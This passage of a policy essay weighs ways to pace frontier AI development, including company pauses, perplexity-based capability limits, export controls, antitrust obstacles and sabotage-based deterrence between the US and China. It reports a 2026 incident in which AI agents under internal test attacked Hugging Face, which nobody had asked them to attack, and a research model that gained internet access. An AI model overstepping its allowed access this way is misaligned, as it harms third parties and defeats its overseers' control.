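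A statement called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, within days of that disclosure. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems design their successors. They do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause, but that the companies wanted the option of one later, with a third party's support.

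Amodei went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He had since changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the Hugging Face break-in showed a group of AI agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet. He thought that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

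Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. He adds that the steps need not come strictly in that order.

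Companies might adopt such measures without any agreement if good practice gives them a market advantage. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible for practices that take little effort, such as publishing a risk assessment. It is less plausible for a long delay, which would hurt a company far more than losing a few recruits.

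The second essay, published on November 30, also announced that Anthropic will not begin pretraining its next model until January, at least six weeks later than planned. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

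Anthropic's training delay probably has little effect on the wider race. The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. Such a small effect is unsurprising, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped. But the forecast covers only the direct effect. The delay would matter more if it led two or three other companies to do the same, or made a law easier to pass.

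OpenAI has paused work twice. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), it announced a two-week halt in August to some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

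These pauses resemble an airline grounding its planes until engineers repair a fault. They can prevent a particular accident, and they show that a frontier company can stop and restart without collapsing. Neither pause depended on what a competitor did or lasted long enough to change who was ahead.

### Agreeing on a limit

Pauses of this kind do not specify how capable a model may become. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggest perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

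Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. An evaluator shows the model a passage one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word) and notes the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. For a passage of *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 3 on the same sentence, and a perfect one would have 1. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity that companies agreed not to go below until they had met the safety conditions.

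Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity would also capture progress from better algorithms, because perplexity falls whenever a model's predictions improve. Companies can also calculate perplexity while a model is still being trained.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but had serious doubts about using perplexity as the measure. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection matters most for a limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so the agreement would have encouraged a company that had reached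 the floor to keep gaining capability that way.

A company could easily game a perplexity limit. Perplexity depends on the passages an evaluator uses, so the company could train a model to do badly on the agreed kind of text while it improved at everything else. Secret and frequently changed passages would help, as would additional tests of what a model can do in practice. But companies would then have to negotiate a set of tests instead of one simple number, and someone would have to run them. The exchange still improves on general promises to be careful, because two competitors are now arguing in public about what a limit should measure.

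### How much time voluntary restraint can buy

The incentive to defect is weaker if all the American companies slow down together, but foreign competition remains. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but Chinese developers might catch up in six or seven months. If that estimate is roughly right, the American companies would lose their lead if they all stopped for even one year.

Slowing down would use up the American lead less quickly than halting, and Chinese developers might slow down too if they rely partly on copying American methods. Export controls could lengthen the lead, which is one reason someone might support both restraint and chip restrictions, as Amodei does. But the same controls give Beijing grounds to suspect that American appeals for restraint are a way to stay ahead. A delay as long as Amodei hopes for would probably need some Chinese cooperation, but talks between the two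 governments have so far produced no limits on either side.

Some developers may also disagree about the danger. Under an informal approach, only persuasion or national law could restrain a company that considers the risk negligible and its chance of winning high.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that try to prevent defection by agreeing among themselves face legal trouble in the United States, where antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

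Competitors who merely act alike normally do not break the law, so the subscribers will have to show that the companies had an agreement. The suit may fail for that reason, but it still shows why effective voluntary restraint is legally difficult. Anthropic runs little legal risk when it delays its own training, but that hardly slows the race. A joint schedule that held every company to the same limit and let each check the others would slow the race much more, but it would also look much more like the kind of arrangement that antitrust law prohibits.

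Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could protect companies that share test results or warn each other about a fault. It would be less reassuring to companies that agreed to delay their products, although such agreements affect the speed of development most directly.

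A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the difficulty, because the companies would not need to agree with one another.

### Whether companies can police themselves

Critics object that the companies taking these steps also decide how long the steps last. On November 18, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the charge that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point out that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what should replace self-regulation.

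The February decision is good evidence for part of the charge. Anthropic made a promise and, when circumstances changed, withdrew it on its own authority. It may have had sound reasons, since a company that paused alone could hand the lead to a less careful rival. But that possibility existed when it made the promise, and it could use the same reasoning the next time a pause would put it at a disadvantage. A state would need a year to leave the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, while a company can end a voluntary pause simply by resuming work.

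The Hugging Face incident also raises doubt about whether companies would know they had something to report. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in on its own, and reported it to the police, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its tests. A company that does not realise its models have escaped cannot warn its government, which then cannot warn another country, even if the US-China channel works perfectly. Placing outside evaluators inside the companies might shorten that delay, depending on how much they can see.

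Governments are currently poorly placed to fill the gap. Chatham House notes that most regulators lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, and depend on developers' own reports or on access that developers choose to grant. Still, the US government restrained companies in 2026 without a treaty. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The administration had published few rules, so companies could not easily predict what would trigger a restriction. It also restricted only access to finished models, not how companies trained new ones.

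Amodei answers the charge of self-policing by calling for legislation. The November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. It presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. On this view, company commitments are a trial run for national law, and critics can fairly judge them by whether the companies still support the law once a legislature sets specific numbers.

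### Preparing the ground for a treaty

Supporters of informal steps also argue that a later treaty will need tools that do not yet exist. Governments cannot set a precise limit on capability without a trusted way to measure it, or rely on inspectors who have never worked inside an AI company. The July statement says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. If Chatham House is right that lasting rules will follow a crisis, governments may have only weeks to write them and will have to use the tests, procedures and contacts they already have.

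Many supporters of a treaty could accept this reasoning, and Scher and colleagues would start with smaller steps. The two sides disagree about what happens if governments stop there. An emergency line and a series of summits might persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, while a treaty became steadily harder to verify. But a government that refused informal steps in order to keep up the pressure for a treaty would give up a modest gain for something that neither Washington nor Beijing is offering.

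Each step should be judged by whether it gives negotiators something they could use. Outside evaluators who learn to check a training run would be useful, and so would a method of measuring capability that competing companies accept. The incident channel would be useful if the two governments agreed on which events to report and then reported one. A general statement that humans should stay in control would add very little, because both governments can already claim to comply.

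## The case for keeping a lead or deterring rivals

Treaties and informal restraint both require a rival's cooperation, so some strategists want a policy that would work without China's. The United States could stay far enough ahead to set its own pace, or states could threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, to deter anyone from finishing one.

### What a lead is for

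The Trump administration treats staying ahead as the goal. It argues that a slowdown would hold back only the country that adopts it, while Chinese developers would catch up and gain whatever economic and military advantages AI brings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump as writing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On this view, the government should help companies build faster and remove regulations that get in their way. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further in 2024, recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most mental work.

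In a more cautious version of the argument, a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Suppose the leader needs 24 more months of work to reach a dangerous level of capability, and its rival is seven months behind. If both work at full speed, the rival will get there in 31 months, so the leader has seven months to spare. It can stop for seven months or slow down over a longer period, but the total delay is the same. If export controls slowed the rival by a fifth, the rival would need almost 39 months, and the leader would have nearly 15 to spare. If the rival's spies also stole the leader's current model at the outset, the spare time would fall to six months. Supporters of a lead therefore want to restrict chip exports and protect model weights as well as build faster.

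The spare months are a national lead, however, and a company that slowed down alone to use them would lose its customers to American competitors. Only a rule for the whole industry could let companies use that lead to work on safety, and Trump has ruled out slowing development.

### How large the lead is

Recent estimates put the American lead at roughly six to nine months. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) put it at about six months from 2022 to early 2025. Epoch AI's average through the end of 2025 was seven months, and the highest estimate from November 2026 was nine. These figures use different measures, so they do not show that the lead has grown. They also leave out large differences between skills, as Kimi K3's uneven results showed.

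A lead of a few months could matter more in future than it does now. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how a small initial advantage might compound, because more capable AI helps its owner build the next system. At the ordinary pace of progress, two products seven months apart may be similar, but if AI systems were doing most of the research, the same gap might separate a useful assistant from a system that no rival could match. A lead would then be more valuable, but rivals would also have more reason to fear it.

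### Export controls in 2026

Export controls are the main way to lengthen the lead without an agreement. A government doesn't need the buyer's consent to block chip sales, and it doesn't have to inspect anyone's training runs.

For much of 2025 and 2026, a large gap in the American controls let Chinese companies use advanced Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. A Biden-era rule would have limited this by requiring licences for exports around the world. The Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, restricted chips worth billions of dollars went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

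The department took a smaller step on May 31, 2026, when it clarified that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company operates elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The guidance, from the department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026), did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had. It also focused on who received the chips, and a Chinese developer could still rent them from a foreign owner.

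The November rule targets Chinese companies' renting of computing power abroad. Exporters now need a licence to ship the covered chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, except to American companies' own data centres there. Foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), so its impact will not be clear before the deadline passes in February 2027.

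AsiaOne reports that the licence requirement exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the department considers less dangerous. This exemption could prove important because two of China's strongest AI developers, Alibaba and ByteDance, grew out of those businesses. Officials will have to distinguish a cluster that recommends products or videos from one that trains a frontier model, although both may contain the same chips.

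Smuggling is harder to measure. The largest case under scrutiny involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. At the hardware prices in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, $12 billion would buy about 380,000 H100-equivalents. If a tenth of that hardware had reached a single Chinese developer, the developer could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in about two and a half months. Nobody has shown publicly that this happened, but with deals this large, one intermediary could make a substantial difference.

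Export controls also depend on political choices that change quickly. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Trump described the dispute as between officials who want to be friendly with China and others who want a "blowup", and called both views acceptable. China can also retaliate. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, Washington agreed in November 2025 to suspend another export rule for a year, and in return Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. Export controls are therefore a weaker substitute for agreement than they first appear, because the United States may have to bargain over them anyway.

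Even strict chip controls would limit only part of what determines progress. Kimi K2 Thinking matched Grok 3 with far less compute, and Meituan trained its model without American chips. A shortage of chips still makes it harder to run many experiments or serve many users, so controls can slow a rival without stopping it. The controls don't limit the leader, so denying chips to China reduces the danger from American AI only if the United States uses the extra time for safety.

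### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of people who want to race but argue that they make racing self-defeating. The usual case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, a state faces three barriers to winning.

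War between great powers is one barrier. A rival government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack while it still could. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The rival might not grasp what was at stake, but then there would be little reason to race against it. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely at such a scale. Or the rival might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no spare time for safety.

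The risk of attack is a problem for the cautious version of the strategy. The longer the lead, the more time the leader has to be careful, but the more reason the rival has to attack. Better security creates a similar problem, because if a rival can't keep up by stealing the leader's research, sabotage may be its only remaining option.

Loss of control is another barrier, and it would be most dangerous with a system able to defeat any army. A superintelligence could overwhelm every other army and AI system only if it improved very quickly, because rivals would match or interrupt slower progress. Rapid improvement would leave researchers little time to develop and test methods of control, and competition would encourage them to take even less.

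A state that avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence would still face a dangerous concentration of power at home. The few people who commanded it could overpower their own government as easily as a foreign one. Katzke and Futerman point out that many Americans want to win the race in order to protect democracy from authoritarian rule. Yet a hasty, secret project would give the public little say over the most powerful weapon its government had ever owned.

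They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the high-risk game in the treaty section. In their example, each state receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. But the numbers are only illustrative, and a government that valued winning alone at more than 10 would face a prisoner's dilemma, so the argument will not persuade anyone who thinks all three barriers are low.

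Katzke and Futerman's argument also leaves room for export controls, since they say the United States can preserve a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. But Chinese officials may not be able to tell which the United States is doing, because both use the same chips and engineers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China does not yet appear determined to race, so a determined American effort might provoke it into competing. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines several signals a leader might send to reassure its rivals, including specifications that require its AI to respect other states' sovereignty. Rivals would still have to believe that the leader could not secretly change those specifications.

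### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A clear threat of attack might stop anyone from starting a superintelligence project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to keep the United States competitive, so they do not treat deterrence as a substitute for a technological lead.

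The argument for deterrence starts with what rivals fear. If a state builds superintelligence and controls it, other states may be at its mercy. If it loses control, they are also in danger. Either way, they have a reason to stop the project before it is finished, and the state that began it should expect them to try.

The threat is against the project itself, and it can escalate in steps. Suppose American intelligence learned that a Chinese laboratory was using thousands of AI agents to design their own successors. Washington might first spy on the laboratory to find out how far the work had gone, and demand that it stop. If the laboratory continued, American operatives could secretly corrupt its training runs. The next step would be an open cyberattack on its computers or power supply, followed by a missile strike on the data centre. China could do the same to an American laboratory. Each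 step is meant to show that the next is possible, so that the target backs down early.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already close to this situation without having agreed to it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives several reasons. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies protect their secrets poorly, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, and military hackers prepare attacks on it. The remaining task is to make the danger more predictable. Governments could discuss which activities would trigger sabotage, and avoid fortifying data centres so heavily that rivals take alarm. Some versions of the proposal would also place data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

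### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, which works by making a first strike a terrible bet. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. The attacker breaks even when the prize is worth

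*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Suppose an attacker would lose 100 from retaliation and 1 from the attack itself. A strike with a 90 percent chance of success is then worthwhile for any prize above about 12. At a 10 percent chance, the prize must exceed 910. Submarines and hidden missiles keep the chance of success close to zero, so no realistic prize is large enough to justify a strike.

The same paper argues that a race to AGI has no equivalent of this second strike. If the winner keeps control of its AI, the loser is too weak to punish it, and if the winner loses control, both suffer. MAIM tries to fill this gap by moving the punishment earlier, while the rival can still deliver it.

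| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Can the trigger be seen? | Usually, since a large missile attack is hard to miss | Often unclear, since the trigger is progress in research |
| Can the threatened attack succeed? | Very probably, since enough weapons survive | Uncertain, since developers can move or rebuild |
| What does the attacker risk? | Little more, since its own country is already under attack | Nuclear war, since the target keeps its arsenal |

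### Seeing the trigger

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warns that American officials could misjudge China's progress in two ways. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, or they might count every chip correctly and miss a new training method that mattered more. His example of the second error is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that surprised senior American officials because it had needed much less hardware than they expected. Closer spying would help, but a state that learned enough to judge a rival's progress might also learn enough to copy the rival's methods.

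Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states need not measure progress exactly. They propose a specific red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

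Their red line is clearer than a vague term such as AGI, but companies may approach it gradually. AI could do half of a laboratory's research one year and nearly all of it the next, with people approving decisions they no longer really make. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because no single step seems to justify a war. Rivals may also have little time to act. David Abecassis of MIRI, who wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) and co-wrote the draft treaty, has argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, which would give rivals time to act if they noticed when the recursion began.

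### Whether sabotage would work

An attack on a data centre might delay a project without ending it. Copies of a trained model could survive the loss of the computers that trained it. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country could also rebuild the site, move training elsewhere or spread it across several locations. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

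A deeper problem is that a determined racer may have very little to lose by ignoring the threat. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that a state that gives in loses its project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. It might as well keep going and hope that the threat is a bluff.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research. It might also avoid methods especially likely to provoke an attack. If it rejected every demand and fortified its data centres, other governments would learn something about its intentions. This is a fair answer to the charge that deterrence would achieve nothing, but it means MAIM would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, and the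 risk of war would grow during the delay.

Protecting frontier projects from hacking and covert sabotage could also make the later steps more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if the projects became highly resistant to both, only missile threats would remain. A government would then have no option between a diplomatic protest and an act of war.

### Whether the attacker would be safe

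Sabotage would leave the target's nuclear weapons untouched. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, in which the United States warned that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think this kind of warning shows that an ambiguous threat can deter, while Wildeford and Delaney think it shows that the United States could deter sabotage. Both are right, but the second point weakens the case for MAIM more than the first supports it.

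Suppose an attack on a data centre had a 50 percent chance of stopping a rival's project and a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The attack would make sense only if domination by the rival was more than a fifth as bad as nuclear war. A government might accept those odds if it was certain that superintelligence was close, but not if it thought superintelligence was unlikely or expected the attack to gain only a few months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, unless there was clear evidence that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

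Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of aggression. They also reject the nuclear standard, because MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation. They think it is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran has no nuclear weapons to answer an attack with, while the United States and China, the two countries that matter most in AI, both have them. The comparison therefore supports threats against a small latecomer much better than threats between those two countries.

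### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, in which peace depended on each side knowing that a first strike could not succeed. MAIM instead depends on keeping such strikes possible. Each side would be watching for an ambiguous threshold, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also invest enough to avoid falling far behind and improve its intelligence on foreign AI. To make itself less vulnerable, it would harden and disperse data centres, conceal parts of the system, and protect power grids and other infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience as an alternative to an all-out race.

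This approach assumes that superintelligence would emerge slowly and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country gained complete control. A state could then tolerate being second for a while and would have little reason to launch a desperate attack. But if AI began to improve itself quickly, resilience might not be enough to protect the state that came second. Amodei believes that AI has already begun to speed up its own development, which makes a slow transition harder to assume.

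The two approaches also conflict over data centres. MAIM works best if they stay concentrated and exposed, while Mazarr would spread some of them out and hide others. Hiding data centres might protect them from attack, but it would make any later agreement harder to verify.

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to such an agreement. They write that minimal versions of MAIM need no treaty, but that more stable ones include verification and enforcement. Rivals would exchange information about their computing power and clarify their red lines, with sabotage as the penalty for a serious breach. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also allows sabotage as a last resort. The more stable form of MAIM would therefore require considerable agreement between rivals, even though the strategy is designed for rivals who cannot agree.

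## The case that "race" and "nuclear" are the wrong descriptions

Treaty drafters, deterrence strategists and people who want to keep a lead in AI all borrow ideas from nuclear history, and most of them assume that the United States and China are racing towards the same goal. Other critics reject both the nuclear comparison and the assumption of a race. They describe AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, many industries use for many purposes. They argue that a system designed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons is a poor model for governing AI, and that constant talk of a race may help to start one.

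### Closer to electricity than to a bomb

The nuclear comparison comes partly from the AI industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as a guide for an international AI institution, and that Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for a regulator on the same scale. The article gives three reasons to reject the comparison.

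AI is a more general technology than nuclear fission. The most important geopolitical use of fission is a weapon, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every sector, most of them commercial, and even armies often use it for tasks such as decision support. AI might help an unskilled person build a weapon of mass destruction, but the article treats that risk as uncertain. It also notes that having more physics PhDs would make such weapons easier to build, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees the way they regulate weapons.

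Another reason is that AI lacks an "excludable" input, one that its owners can deny to everyone else. Plutonium and enriched uranium are such inputs for nuclear weapons. AI developers need chips and knowledge, but smugglers can move chips, rivals can learn to make them, and anyone can copy knowledge.

The last reason is that AI's strategic value, like that of engines or aircraft carriers, depends on how well the technology performs. With nuclear weapons, the main question is whether a country has one, because even a crude bomb transforms its position in a way that an old AI model does not.

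The article describes the non-proliferation system as "essentially an export cartel", which works only while its members control something others cannot get without them. If freely available models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the few companies at the frontier will not prevent most of the uses that matter.

AI Frontiers favors improving the institutions that already govern the areas where people use AI. The examples it would follow include the US Food and Drug Administration, the UN agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications, and the Law of the Sea convention. Under this approach, a medical regulator would judge software that reads scans, bank supervisors would judge software that approves loans, and standards bodies would work out how to test both.

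Some of these models are stricter than they sound. The American drug regulator keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker shows it is safe and effective. The two UN agencies are based on treaties, and the Law of the Sea convention is itself a treaty. Someone can therefore reject the nuclear model and still want binding agreements. The dispute is over whether rules should apply to particular uses of AI or to the creation of the most powerful AI models.

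### The dangerous frontier of a useful technology

A technology can be useful almost everywhere and still have a dangerous frontier. Industry relies on chemistry for plastics, fertiliser and medicines, yet states have banned nerve agents by treaty and send inspectors to chemical plants. That ban is workable because a nerve agent is a distinct substance. Frontier AI is harder to divide, because a single model can write accounting software and find a way into a bank's network. This makes it difficult to ban only the dangerous part, but also difficult to regulate by sector, since no one regulator is responsible for the whole model.

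Sector rules also tend to apply only once someone puts a system to use. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test inside the company, so no medical or banking regulator had reason to watch them. The break-in also weakens the comparison with a physics degree, because the models carried out the attack themselves.

AI Frontiers concedes that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting strategic advantage. AI would then resemble the bomb in the respect that matters most. But the article calls superintelligence "an ambiguous and unproven concept" and bases its advice on current AI. Its argument is therefore stronger for the systems most people use than for the ones treaty supporters want to prevent. A reader who expects superintelligence within a few years could accept nearly everything it says about current AI and still want special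 controls on the most advanced systems.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The word "race" covers several kinds of contest. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates a military race from an economic one, which it compares to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. China is clearly competing in the economic race, but it is harder to tell whether its government is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States does.

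Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, has produced much of the work arguing against the idea of an AI race. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), he and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan-style project. They wrote that the government was instead promoting the use of AI across the economy through its AI+ Initiative.

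Official Chinese documents support this account. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious state project would need to do. In April, Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told a congressional committee that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that their goal is to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030, and that the United States has no equivalent target.

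In a July speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) placed AI in a line of inventions that began with the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese president called for open-source development and for AI to remain under human control. He also announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, had been established. Xinhua calls it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and says it will help developing countries build, use and govern the technology. China also promised those countries 5,000 training places over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 of them.

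Speeches are weak evidence of intent, because a government that was secretly racing could make the same ones. Spending is better evidence. According to Transformer, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese companies have also published the weights of their leading models, which a government would have a strong reason to prevent if it were convinced that the best model would determine the balance of power this century.

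But both facts have other explanations. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scaling up computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the shortage explains their restraint, that restraint could end when the shortage does. Publishing weights also attracts users and undercuts American companies that charge for access, and a laboratory could stop publishing them once it took the lead.

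Meanwhile, the contest at the frontier has intensified. Zhou Li (2026), in a Chinese essay on the state of AI, describes an escalating contest between models and presents the latest ones from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu as a collective breakthrough. One of them, Kimi K3, ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent evaluation. VandeHei writes that both governments believe the country with the most powerful AI will hold power and set global standards. China's Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times and devotes a chapter to computing power. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China can pursue wide adoption and frontier ambitions at once.

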